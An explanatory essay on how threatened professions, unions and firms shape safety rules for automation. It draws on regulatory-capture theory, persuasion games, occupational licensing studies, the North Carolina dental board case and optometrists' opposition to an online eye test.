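# How incumbent industries shape safety rules for automation that threatens them

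## How a threatened industry can influence safety rules

Governments usually write safety rules for automation while people are still doing the work it could take over, and those people have strong views on what the rules should be. An incumbent is a profession, union, firm or industry already doing work that a new technology could take over. Optometrists are incumbents with respect to online eye tests, taxi drivers with respect to self-driving cars, and airline pilots with respect to cockpits that need fewer pilots.

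Incumbents know the work, including failures that manuals leave out. They also earn more, for longer, if competing automation arrives late or costs more than necessary. Their warnings can therefore be sound, self-serving or, as is probably usual, both. Some economic theories predict that such warnings lead to bad rules, and others that they lead to good ones. These theories disagree less than one might expect, because much of the difference comes from what they assume the regulator can check.

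### Who the incumbents are and how they act

Professions such as medicine and law hold the strongest position, because the law reserves their work for people with an occupational licence. Doing this work without a licence is the offence of unauthorised practice, and it is often unclear whether a company commits it by selling software that does the work. Unions have no such monopoly, but they have members who vote, contracts that employers must honour, and the threat of a strike. Established firms have money, lawyers and often decades of dealings with the agency that will write the rule.

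ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists lobbying, campaign money and jobs for politicians after they leave office as ways an industry can influence rules. Licensed professions have a more direct route through licensing boards, the public bodies that grant and police licences. Members of the occupation usually fill most of a board's seats, so the people who decide whether a new service counts as practising the profession are often people who would lose customers to it.

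Agencies that propose a rule commonly invite written comments, and businesses may write most of them. Ambec and Coria (2026), in *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders*, gathered 4,939 comments from European Union consultations on hazardous chemicals. Firms and industry bodies had sent 3,610 of them. An incumbent can also go to court, either to overturn a permit that an agency gave to a newcomer or to have the newcomer's service declared unauthorised practice. Even a losing suit can delay a small company by months it cannot spare.

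A union can negotiate a minimum crew size or a limit on new machinery in its contract with an employer. This doesn't require a regulator, and nobody has to show that the machinery is dangerous.

### Theories that predict harm

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and that it mainly serves them. Politicians need votes and resources, which an industry can supply, and in return the state can use its power to coerce on the industry's behalf. Economists had mostly treated regulation as a sometimes flawed remedy for market failures. People now call what Stigler described regulatory capture, the steering of a regulator or a rule towards a private group's interest and away from the public's, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the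 phrase doesn't appear in his article.

Stigler listed four favours an industry might want: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, power over substitute and complementary products, and fixed prices. Cash is usually a poor choice because every newcomer to the industry would take a share of it, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with those already inside. Automation is mostly a substitute. Stigler's examples of industries opposing substitutes were butter producers who wanted to suppress margarine and building unions that used building codes to oppose labour-saving materials. Building codes are safety rules, so the theory covered the use of safety rules against labour-saving products from the start.

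On this account, voters put up with such rules because each loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile. A person who pays slightly more for a haircut has no reason to study the law on barbers, while barbers have a strong reason to. Small groups also find it easier to make their members share the cost of a campaign.

Trucks began to take freight from American railroads in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Both kinds of truck wear out a road equally fast, but those serving two or more stations competed with the railroad. This is a very clear example of a protectionist rule, meaning a rule whose main effect is to shield incumbents from competition, whatever reason anyone gives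 for it.

The evidence from the other states is less clear. Stigler compared weight limits across the country and found them higher where farms owned more trucks, where railroads' average haul was longer (trucks were weak competitors over long distances) and where more of the highways had a good surface. Each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher for four-wheel trucks. But road surface is a legitimate reason for a weight limit, because heavy trucks break up weak roads. The regression therefore picks up the influence of both a real hazard and a rival industry's interest on the rules.

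Stigler's test on licensing gave weaker results. For eleven occupations, he tried to predict when each state first required a licence, using the occupation's size and its concentration in cities. Nine of the 22 estimates were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". Later studies of licensing have much better data. A critic writing in ProMarket names overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, kept Stigler's insight but took a less absolute view. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, in *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may do good on balance and still hold back competition. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, which a large established company can afford far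 more easily than a small innovator can.

Stigler also expected an occupation to struggle to win favorable regulation if it faced a cohesive opponent, such as a handful of large employers, and to do better if it served a scattered public. Companies that build self-driving cars or language models are more like the large employers, and they have their own lobbyists, so his theory suggests that they would win some fights over safety rules.

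Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes coalitions in which one group supports a rule on moral or safety grounds and another supports it because it profits. The name comes from laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle had gone to Washington to teach regulators some economics and expected industry to favour less costly rules, but met industry representatives who were afraid of losing the costly ones. Yandle listed protection from technological change among the things that industry and labour want from regulators.

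Yandle added that regulators want to avoid mistakes, limit the work of enforcing rules, and avoid annoying legislators whose districts have workers in the industry. Simple rules that apply to everyone leave fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. This partly explains the appeal of human-presence rules, which require a person to be on board, at the controls or approving each decision of an automated system. An inspector can count the people in a vehicle in seconds, while measuring how often its software errs takes months and involves disputes about statistics.

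Such coalitions do break up. Yandle lists several causes, including new information that shows voters how little they gain from a rule, and new technology that makes the protected business obsolete. Microwave and satellite links did this to the American telephone monopoly, which was barred from the more promising field. Incumbents therefore want protection from technological change, which is also one of the things most likely to end that protection. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), in which a later regulatory economist applies the theory to a career under several administrations, found the coalitions everywhere, but the moral arguments that succeeded varied widely depending on who was in power.

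The bootleggers' support for restrictions on alcohol did not make the Baptists wrong, since drink did ruin people. With automation, the same group often plays both roles. A union can sincerely believe that a machine will kill somebody and also know that it will eliminate 2,000 jobs. A July 2026 post on Conversable Economist describes how occupational regulation tends to begin: in every line of work, a customer is eventually harmed, some people want to prevent a repeat, and workers already in the field want fewer competitors.

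In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed that an incumbent can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if they stay in business. They compared this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take losses first or have more money than they do, and it benefits immediately because rivals with higher costs produce less. For example, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the incumbent almost nothing.

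Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones. The tactic pays if the price the dominant firm can charge, while selling the same amount as before, rises by more than its own average cost. Worked through, that comes to

ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − s) × η]) > ΔAC

Here ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises, and η measures how strongly the small firms' output responds to price. If buyers cannot cut back at all (ε = 0), the price rises by the full increase in the small firms' costs. If buyers leave at the slightest price increase, the dominant firm gains nothing. The tactic therefore works best for products people must have, such as prescription drugs.

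A rule requiring a human to be present fits this model closely. The incumbent already employs the human, so its average cost barely changes (ΔAC is about zero), while the newcomer loses its main advantage, which was operating without one. Bargaining can also raise rivals' costs by more than the incumbent's. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small, labour-intensive firms than for their large, mechanised competitors.

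They find that a tactic leaves society worse off if it raises costs and prices without increasing demand. But if it also makes buyers value the product more, as a rule that makes a dangerous product safe does, that gain must be weighed against the higher price. The model can't be used to tell whether the hazard is real.

### Theories that predict benefit

A regulator can learn a lot from people who want something from it, provided they cannot forge their evidence. Economists study this with persuasion games, which *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) describes as games in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence what they do. Sellers may withhold information but may not lie. One of Milgrom's examples is a salesman with a chart of what different furnaces cost to run. Suppose every salesman has such a chart. The one whose furnace is cheapest to run shows it.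 Buyers then know that a salesman who shows no chart is not selling the cheapest, so the salesman with the second cheapest does better to show his too. The same reasoning applies to each salesman in turn, until only the one with the most expensive furnace has nothing to gain from showing his chart, and buyers can infer from his silence that his furnace is the most expensive.

The argument depends on a sceptical buyer who knows that the information exists and what the seller wants. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts 1985, published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 1986) examines what happens when several parties with different interests supply the facts. If the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want, competition between them may be unnecessary, because one party's silence already reveals enough. If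 the decision maker is naive or badly informed, competition is generally not enough. But it can make up for much of what the decision maker does not know if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the decision maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare.

A profession and a company that wants to automate its work each have reason to publish what the other hides, but they may not have the information. Gentzkow and Kamenica studied when competition among persuaders is sure to reveal at least as much information as collusion would. Roughly, each party must be able to reveal on its own any further fact that the parties could have revealed together. In disputes over automation, the parties often can't do this, because the developer holds the logs of what its system did and the incumbent holds any records of what people did before. Some facts also suit neither side. If half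 of the examinations they are fighting over are unnecessary, both have an interest in not mentioning it.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) showed in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing evidence is expensive, each informant may disclose less because there are other informants, and that having more informants can leave the decision maker worse off.

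All of this assumes that somebody has already gathered the evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines how to motivate people to gather it. A regulator might hire one neutral investigator to look for both the dangers and the benefits of a machine, but be able to base the investigator's pay only on the decision that follows. If the investigator works hard and finds strong evidence on both sides, the two cancel out and the regulator leaves things as they are. The regulator does the same if the investigator does nothing and finds nothing. The investigator is paid the same in both cases, so has little reason to work hard. Two advocates, one who gains if the regulator restricts the machine and one who gains if the regulator permits it, each have a reason to look for evidence, as opposing sides do in court.

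The argument assumes that advocates are paid according to the outcome, though it may not need that assumption. *Partisan Advocates* extends the set-up to rewards that depend on the information itself and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. With automation, the regulator does not have to hire anyone, because the union saves jobs by finding a defect and the developer gains a market by finding a benefit. The scheme fails when one side cannot afford to investigate, or when an advocate can hide what it finds and no one else can discover it. It also neglects the interests of any patient or passenger whom neither side represents.

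The EU's chemical consultations allow a check of Ambec and Coria's model against real decisions. In the model, a recommendation that everyone could have predicted carries no information, while one that goes against a party's known leaning is decisive. Only 3% of firms' comments supported regulating the chemical, against 90% of those from environmental and other non-governmental organisations. As the model predicts, support from firms tracked the outcome better. It averaged 11% for chemicals the EU went on to regulate and 4% for the rest, while support from the organisations averaged 94% and 92%. One figure fits the model poorly, because chemicals with at least one firm in favour of regulation were, if anything, less common among those the EU regulated (40%) than among those it did not (52%). These are also correlations, and a more harmful chemical will attract both a firm's support for regulation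 and a regulator's attention, whether or not the regulator reads the comments.

A regulator learns little when a drivers' union that wants driverless cars off the road calls them unsafe, just as it learns little when a chemical company that wants its product left alone calls that product safe. It would learn more if the union called a driverless car safe. Requiring advisers to disclose their interests does not always help. *Advisors with hidden motives* (2025) found that forced disclosure of motives brings out more evidence only under some conditions on the buyer's demand.

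### A worked example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a regulator thinks a new automated device has a 30% chance of posing a serious hazard. Of 100 such devices, 30 would be dangerous and 70 safe.

The incumbent profession sends a letter warning about the device. It would have sent the same letter about any of the 100 devices, dangerous or safe, because all of them threaten its income. The letter therefore leaves the estimate at 30%, however many members sign.

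Now suppose the incumbent can do more than write letters. It can test the device and document a defect in a form the regulator can check. When the hazard is real it manages this with probability 0.8. When there is no hazard it still manages it with probability 0.1, through a fluke result or a fault that turns out not to matter. Of the 30 dangerous devices it documents 24, and of the 70 safe ones it documents 7. If the documentation arrives, the chance that the hazard is real is

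(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 77%.

If no evidence arrives, the device is one of the 69 undocumented ones, of which 6 are dangerous, so the estimated chance that it is dangerous drops to about 9%. Failing to produce evidence can therefore badly weaken the incumbent's case.

The average of the two outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 30%. So if the regulator interprets silence correctly, an incumbent cannot raise the estimate on average by offering proof. It can gain by persuading the regulator to act on the letter alone, which gives the regulator a good reason to ask for the proof.

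These estimates depend heavily on the incumbent's access to the developer's data. If the data is private, the incumbent might document a real hazard only one time in five. Its silence then lowers the estimated chance of a hazard only from 30% to 28%, which should not reassure the regulator. The estimates also depend on how well the incumbent's claims are checked. If loose standards let it "document" a defect in half of the safe devices, a report raises the estimate only to 41%. The regulator's decision also depends on how severe the harm would be. A 9% chance of a crash that kills 200 people may justify a rule even if a 77% chance of blurred vision does not.

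### Five questions for any case

1. Is the hazard real? Evidence that the incumbent profits from a rule says nothing on this point, in either direction. It has to come from the device, the patients or the road.

2. Does the rule address the hazard? A weight limit protects a road. A weight limit that changes with the number of railroad stations on the route protects something else.

3. Does the human baseline have to meet the same standard? The human baseline is the rate of error or harm when people do the same task. A machine that makes mistakes may still make fewer than the person it would replace, and a rule that counts only the machine's mistakes will miss this. The comparison can go against the machine too, especially where developers test it on easy cases.

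4. Who supplied evidence that others could check? This means looking for test results, incident records and data that the other side could examine and dispute, and for anyone who spoke against their own interest. It also means asking who had access, since an incumbent cannot document what a developer will not release.

5. Does the rule change when the evidence does? A safety rule should tighten after bad results and loosen after good ones. Some rules have this built in through an expiry date, a scheduled review, or a waiver, which is a regulator's permission to depart from a rule, usually for a limited time and on conditions. A rule that stays put after the hazard has gone probably has a bootlegger behind it, or at least nobody with a reason to repeal it.

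## What studies of occupational licensing show about professional influence

Stigler's test of when states began to license work covered only eleven occupations. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025, revised June 2026) repeated the test with more than 250, using their database of when each state and the federal government began to regulate these occupations between 1870 and 2020. The paper is probably the best evidence available on whether organised professions get the rules they want, and it shows that they mostly do. But legislators have also been more willing to license dangerous work than harmless work, so the data are consistent with both professional self-interest and concern for public safety.

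More than 20% of American workers are now in licensed occupations, up from about 6% in 1950. Twice as many workers hold a licence as belong to a union.

### Danger, competition and organisation

Carollo and colleagues needed to measure how risky a job is. They were wary of asking workers, because having a licence may lead them to think of their job as risky. So they trained a model to predict a job's risk from a written description of its tasks, and applied it to recent job descriptions and to government dictionaries of occupations from 1939 and 1977. The risk score combines how serious a mistake would be with how often and how freely the worker makes decisions. They built similar scores for complexity and contact with the public.

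In 2020, an occupation that scored one standard deviation higher on risk was 7 percentage points more likely to be regulated in a given state. The difference was also 7 points for complexity, and it was 9 points for contact with the public. Every state licenses barbers and cosmetologists, even though they score below average on both risk and complexity.

Under the paper's theory, a politician who cared only about a profession's contributions could still license the dangerous jobs first. A licence helps a profession by keeping rivals out, and it can also make customers willing to pay more because they trust the work. That second gain is largest where customers have most to fear from bad work, so licensing dangerous jobs first may not show that legislators had the public in mind. The theory also predicts that rules will often be stricter than is good for the public, because an organised profession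 has more political influence than its unorganised customers.

The history of repeal fits that prediction. States permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the laws in the database, and many of those covered occupations that had nearly disappeared, such as horseshoers, ore assayers and watchmakers. States could also choose certification, which reserves a job title but lets anyone do the work, or registration, which only requires workers to sign up. Licences eventually replaced more than half of these milder rules.

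The closest thing in the paper to automation is immigration. Large numbers of Europeans arrived in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and Carollo and colleagues asked whether occupations that faced more of them were more likely to become regulated. A simple comparison would mislead, because a booming trade might attract both immigrants and regulators. They therefore predicted the number of newcomers from where earlier migrants had settled and what work they did:

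predicted newcomers per native worker = Σ (A × B × C) ÷ N

For each country of origin, A is the share of its earlier migrants who lived in the state, B is the share of its earlier migrants in all other states who did the job, and C is the number of people who arrived from that country over the past five years. The sum runs over all countries, and N is the number of native-born workers already doing the job in the state. Suppose 50,000 people arrive from one country, a fifth of its earlier migrants live in New York, and 1% of its earlier migrants in other states are barbers. The formula predicts 100 new barbers in New York. If the state has 1,000 native-born barbers, that is 0.1 predicted newcomers per native-born barber.

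In years when at least one state acted, one extra predicted newcomer per native worker raised a given state's chance of regulating an occupation by about 11 percentage points, and its chance of requiring a full licence by about 13. One newcomer per native worker is a huge inflow, and for the barbers in the example the chance would rise by only about one point. After a state regulated an occupation, the formula predicted the number of immigrants entering it less accurately, which suggests that the rules kept some of them out. Many of the early laws required American citizenship, which has little to do with competence, so a belief that newcomers did worse work may not fully explain the laws.

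The strongest evidence of influence comes from when professional associations were founded. State associations formed in different years, so researchers can compare, for example, dentistry in a state where dentists had just organised with dentistry in states where they had not. Carollo and colleagues collected founding dates for 411 associations in nine large occupations, including accountants, lawyers, nurses and pharmacists. Within five years of an association's founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation. This likelihood had not been rising unusually before the association was founded. The founding of national associations had no visible effect on when states regulated, perhaps because state legislatures pass the laws.

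A preliminary draft by Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2022) under the same title put the effect at about 15 points, so the exact size depends somewhat on data and method. A harder problem is why associations form. In 1906 a Maryland nurses' association described state registration as the main early business of all such societies, and reported that twelve of the twenty-one had already won it. If nurses organised to get a law, the founding date marks the start of a campaign, which they may have begun when they thought they could win. The 20 points would then partly reflect the conditions that made winning likely.

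Civil engineers are an exception, as regulation did not become more likely after they organised. The American Society of Civil Engineers at first opposed licensing and worked to defeat bills in several states. This is consistent with associations getting what they ask for, but it is only one occupation.

Since 1980, an occupation's size has become a weak predictor of when a state will license it, and party control is now a stronger one. The yearly chance of new regulation averages about 1%. Democratic control of a state's government raises it by about 0.18 percentage points, and Republican control lowers it by about 0.27. Carollo and colleagues suggest that politicians initiate more of the recent laws. The federal government also effectively forced states to license some occupations, including commercial drivers. Estimates from the decades when professions were first organising may therefore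 overstate what an association can get from a legislature today.

### Doctors' money and nurses' independence

Professions also fight over rules that already exist. Nurse practitioners are nurses with at least a master's degree who can diagnose and treat many conditions. Scope-of-practice laws determine what they may do without a doctor. In Georgia, a nurse practitioner must have a supervising physician and may face limits on writing prescriptions, according to Econofact.

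McMichael (2017), in *The Demand for Healthcare Regulation*, compared state laws on nurse practitioners and physician assistants with what healthcare groups spent on state elections. States were more likely to restrict these practitioners where physicians' groups spent more, and more likely to let them work independently where hospital groups spent more. Spending by nurses' groups had a smaller effect, and spending by the groups that include physician assistants had almost none.

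The hospitals' role may be the most relevant to automation. Hospitals can save money by having nurse practitioners do doctors' work, so they have a reason to pay for an opposing campaign to allow it. As Stigler would have expected, a cohesive opponent seems to have changed the law. The nurses and assistants whose work was at stake had much less influence than their employers.

This correlation could mean that donations change laws, or that groups donate more in states whose politicians already agree with them. McMichael favours the view that groups spend money expecting a return. He also argues in *Occupational Licensing and the Opioid Crisis* that interest groups drove these restrictions and that research has discredited many of the traditional reasons for them. He has taken a position in the dispute, so his findings deserve the same scrutiny as those of anyone else who has.

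### Who sits on the boards

Members of a licensed profession usually control the board that regulates it. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, reviewed the laws of all fifty states and found 1,790 licensing boards. State law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members who are working licence holders regulated by that board. About 78% of the boards can write rules.

The real share under professional control is probably higher. Allensworth counted only what the statutes require, and on some boards the seats for members of the public stay empty or have no vote. Slivinski (2022), in *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, adds that in dozens of states the governor must choose a board's industry members from a list that the profession's association draws up. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, some cosmetology boards reserve seats for owners of beauty schools, which earn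 tuition from the training the boards require.

The number of seats a profession holds on a licensing board doesn't show how those members vote. A dentist on a board may know better than anyone which procedures go wrong, and may be willing to vote against other dentists' interests. We have to look at cases to see what a board does when a cheaper competitor appears.

### The teeth-whitening case

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s and earned good money from it. By 2003, non-dentists were offering the service for less, some from kiosks in shopping malls. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), few complaints mentioned possible harm to customers, and most were mainly about the low prices.

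Practising dentists, elected by other dentists, held six of the dental board's eight seats. A dentist led the board's investigation of teeth whitening by non-dentists, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentist whitening providers and manufacturers to stop, many warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also wrote to mall operators, suggesting they consider expelling whitening kiosks. The state's dental law predated teeth whitening and did not mention it. An independent commission would have reviewed a formal rule on whitening, but the board never made one. The letters still drove the non-dentists out of the market.

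The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a complaint in 2010. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument, citing extensive evidence that teeth whitening by non-dentists is safe. At the Supreme Court, the dispute was about whether the board was immune from federal competition law. The Court had held since 1943 that this law does not apply to a state's own acts, and the board argued that its acts counted as the state's.

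The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has immunity only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions as well as the procedure, must be able to veto or change them, and must not compete in the market itself. The state must actually use its power to supervise. North Carolina had not supervised the letters at all, and its officials may not have known about them. The majority worried that professionals can confuse their own interests with the public's without noticing, but did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

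Justice Alito, dissenting, agreed that people had long suspected licensing boards of serving their professions. But the board was a state agency, and in his view that was enough to exempt it from federal antitrust law. In the 1943 case, the Court had upheld a Californian scheme to support raisin prices that took effect only if most of the growers approved it. Alito also defended putting practitioners on boards, because outsiders such as accountants would be less tempted to favour dentists but would know little about dentistry. He complained that the Court had not explained what a "controlling number" of members was, or whether a dentist who stopped practising for a short term on the board would still count as active in the market.

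Allensworth reports that a wave of lawsuits against boards followed the ruling, and that few states even arguably supervised their boards. The ruling still allows protectionist rules, so a legislature can reserve teeth whitening for dentists if it says so openly. But the ruling makes it harder for a board to stretch an old law to cover a new service and drive out competitors by sending them letters. A software company could face the same tactic, since its product may also be newer than the law a board says it breaks.

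### Did the rules make anyone safer?

The 2022 draft by Carollo and colleagues sets out when customers can gain from a licence. If they can already tell good work from bad, a licence only raises prices and leaves all of them worse off. If they can't, a licence can drive out some of the bad work. Customers who care a lot about quality may gain, while those who would have accepted a cheaper and riskier service lose.

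The best example of a benefit from licensing comes from American midwives in the early twentieth century. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown, Charles and Rees (2020) compared states and cities that began requiring midwives to hold licences at different times between 1900 and 1940. Maternal deaths fell by about 7% where licensing was introduced. Deaths among non-white infants may also have fallen, but that evidence is weaker. Places that licensed midwives might also have been improving public health in other ways, although the differences in timing help to separate the effect of licensing from those improvements.

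More recent studies of nurse practitioners mostly find that restrictions raise costs without improving safety. Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that stricter limits on nurse practitioners raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3% to 16%. Infant deaths and malpractice premiums did not change measurably. Both are blunt measures of quality, since very few check-ups end in a death or a lawsuit whoever carries them out, and a modest decline in care could go unnoticed.

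Other measures give similar results. McMichael (2025), in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, found little sign that nurse practitioners take on specialist work once states loosen the rules, which is one danger opponents might fear. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* compares states before and after they let nurse practitioners work independently, and finds that parents rated their children's health more highly afterward. Parents' ratings are subjective, but they would probably not rise if care had become much worse.

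McMichael et al. (2017), in *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates*, found that looser laws cut the number of malpractice payments by physicians by as much as 31%. This may not mean that patients are safer, because doctors who no longer supervise a nurse may no longer be liable for the nurse's mistakes.

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and Brynjolfsson, 2024) uses records from a large online platform where customers hire tradespeople to work on their homes. Customers responded more to reviews than to whether the platform had verified a licence. States with stricter licensing for a trade had less competition and higher prices, and their customers were no more satisfied. In *Does occupational licensing protect the public?*, Empower Mississippi, which campaigns for lighter rules, reports a survey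 in which only 61% of customers knew whether their tradesperson had a licence, and most of them found out when they signed the contract.

Customers who write reviews are much better at catching a late plumber or a leak than wiring that will start a fire eight years later. A study that measures quality by customer satisfaction will therefore miss the rare, serious failures that licensing is supposed to prevent. The same problem applies to studies of any technology whose failures are uncommon and hard to see.

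The evidence on pay is more consistent than the evidence on safety. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) studied 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers. Some of that gap may reflect skills that surveys do not record. Medical school figures also suggest that the supply of doctors is restricted. According to figures cited by Conversable Economist, the American population grew by 50% between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places in traditional medical schools grew by 34%. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants for every place.

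Critics of licensing sometimes go further than this evidence allows. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, writes that existing evidence does not support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers. The midwives are a clear counterexample. The Institute for Justice also opposes licensing, but its *Across Occupations, Research Finds Licensing Benefits Few but Costs Many* is more careful. It describes research on safety and quality as sparse and says that most of it finds little benefit. The institute's table of earlier studies, *Appendix C*, includes a benefit for customers of real estate brokers, a mixed result for dentists and no effect for teachers in New York City.

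### The case for licensing

Pasquale and Vaheesan, in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 2)*, think critics of licensing have claimed too much on thin evidence, and that some occupations need stricter rules. They point to 43 deaths over ten years in unlicensed day care facilities in Virginia, and to nursing homes that fail frail residents because health aides have too little training. The day care figure would be more persuasive if they also gave the death rate in licensed facilities. But they are right that we can learn little about any particular occupation from an average across many, and they ask critics to examine licensed occupations one at a time.

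Pasquale and Vaheesan object more fundamentally to the idea that a licence is justified only if it protects consumers. Governments create markets through property law, contracts and patents, all of which give some people power over others. They see licensing as another such rule, and think a democratic government may use it to raise wages, keep employment stable or limit the power of large companies. They criticise FTC officials who told a Chicago alderman in 2014, during a debate about ride-hailing apps, that consumer protection was the only legitimate aim.

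Pasquale and Vaheesan also argue that it is unfair for governments to tell workers to invest in training and then propose to remove the licence that made it worthwhile. They point out that some treaties let companies claim compensation when new regulation ruins their investments, and ask why workers should have no similar right when deregulation ruins theirs. Someone who spent years qualifying for a job that software then takes over could make a similar argument.

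This is a serious case for protecting people's incomes, but a weaker one for doing so through a safety rule. If the stated aim is to protect drivers' wages, a legislature can debate what that is worth and who should pay, and it could choose compensation or retraining instead. If it calls the rule a safety measure, the debate will be about crash statistics, and drivers could lose the protection when the statistics improve, even though they need it as much as before. Pasquale and Vaheesan accept that some licensing rules hurt marginalised groups, who may be the people least able to afford the training.

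Carollo and colleagues retell an old, possibly apocryphal story about a governor who asked the representatives of a trade whether they wanted a licensing law to protect the public's safety or to create a monopoly. Their spokesman said they were interested in "a little of each".

### When the competitor is a machine

Nearly all the competitors in these studies were people, who can join the profession that excludes them. An immigrant barber could learn English and take the examination. Software usually can't get a licence, because licences are for individuals. A licensing law might therefore ban a program outright or not apply to it.

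Large technology companies are more like the hospitals in McMichael's study than the nurses, and hospitals will sometimes be on their side. But a start-up with one product and little cash could be as easy to frighten as the owner of a teeth-whitening kiosk. Studies of licensing also offer little evidence about unions and their contracts.

A bad software update can endanger every user on the same day, whereas a careless midwife endangers only her own patients. But a developer can test one version of a program on thousands of cases before release, and nobody can test a midwife that way.

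Which safety studies are relevant therefore depends on how well the automated system has been tested. Nurse practitioners already had years of clinical training when states loosened the rules, so the finding that patients came to no measurable harm is a poor guide to an untested system. Such a system is more like the midwives of 1900, some of whom were skilled and some dangerous, with no easy way for a family to tell which. Once a system has a long record that others can check against human performance, the comparison with nurse practitioners becomes more reasonable, and a rule that still requires a doctor to approve everything the system does is harder to defend.

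## Optometrists and online eye tests

Opternative, a Chicago company renamed Visibly in 2018, sold an online vision test that let people renew a prescription for glasses or contact lenses without visiting an optometrist. In spring 2016, the optometrists' national association asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, to take the test off the market. Also that spring, their South Carolina association lobbied for a law against prescribing lenses from such a test alone. Much of the complaint to the FDA concerned missing evidence, which the company could collect, but the South Carolina law bans these prescriptions however accurate the test becomes.

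### What the test measured and what it left out

An ordinary eye examination combines refraction, which means finding the lens that gives the sharpest vision, with a check of the eye itself for disease. To measure refraction, an optometrist puts trial lenses in front of the eye and the patient says which one makes the chart clearer. Opternative automated only the refraction. The South Carolina Supreme Court's *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*, a ruling of January 2026, sets out the steps:

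1. The user, who must be between 18 and 55 and have had a lens prescription before, fills in a medical history.
2. Standing ten feet from a computer screen, the user answers questions about what it shows, by voice or on a phone.
3. For $35, the user can send the results to an optometrist or an ophthalmologist (a medical doctor who specialises in eyes) in the same state.
4. That doctor writes a prescription, typically within 24 hours, or decides that one would not be appropriate.

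Blurred vision alone does not show whether a person is nearsighted or farsighted. According to the optometrists' complaint, reported in *Association Calls on FDA to Regulate Online Vision Exam as Medical* (Brennan, 2016), Opternative tried to determine this by asking about the person's previous prescription and about eye strain at near and far distances. The optometrists objected that most people who need glasses have no such symptoms.

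Nobody looked at the user's eyes at any stage of the online test. Melvin Shipp, an optometry professor who gave evidence in the South Carolina case, said an examination can find glaucoma, cataracts, macular degeneration and signs of diabetes or high blood pressure. Glaucoma matters most here because it can destroy part of a person's sight before they notice anything wrong. A badly fitting contact lens can also scar the cornea, the clear front of the eye, without causing symptoms.

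Opternative's website told users that the test did not assess eye health and that they should have a full examination every year. Shipp worried that some users would mistake the test for a full examination. Aaron Dallek, a co-founder, said in Optometry Times' *Are you ready for online refraction* that the service was for healthy people who needed a new prescription but perhaps not a full examination that year. He pointed out that the optometrists' own association recommended an examination only every two years for healthy adults up to 60.

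### The complaint to the FDA

*AOA Public Health Advisory on the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Announcement* quotes the American Optometric Association's complaint of 4 April 2016. The association wanted the test off the market until the FDA had studied it. It asked the agency to require, at a minimum, a description of how the software produced each part of a prescription, data validating each method, and proof that people could test themselves properly by following the instructions. These requests were reasonable, since the company advertised its test as no less accurate than a visit to an optometrist.

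The company's evidence was weak. Dallek had told Healio (2015) that a clinical trial showed the test to be statistically equivalent to an in-office exam. An optometrist who looked up the trial for the American Optometric Association found that it had 30 participants, with prescriptions from zero to −4 dioptres (units of lens strength, negative for nearsightedness and positive for farsightedness). Opternative accepted customers with prescriptions from −5.5 to +2.5, although the trial had included no one who was farsighted or had a prescription stronger than −4. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Refraction Determination Analysis*, a registry entry for apparently the same trial, shows that it was limited to people aged 18 to 40 with healthy eyes.

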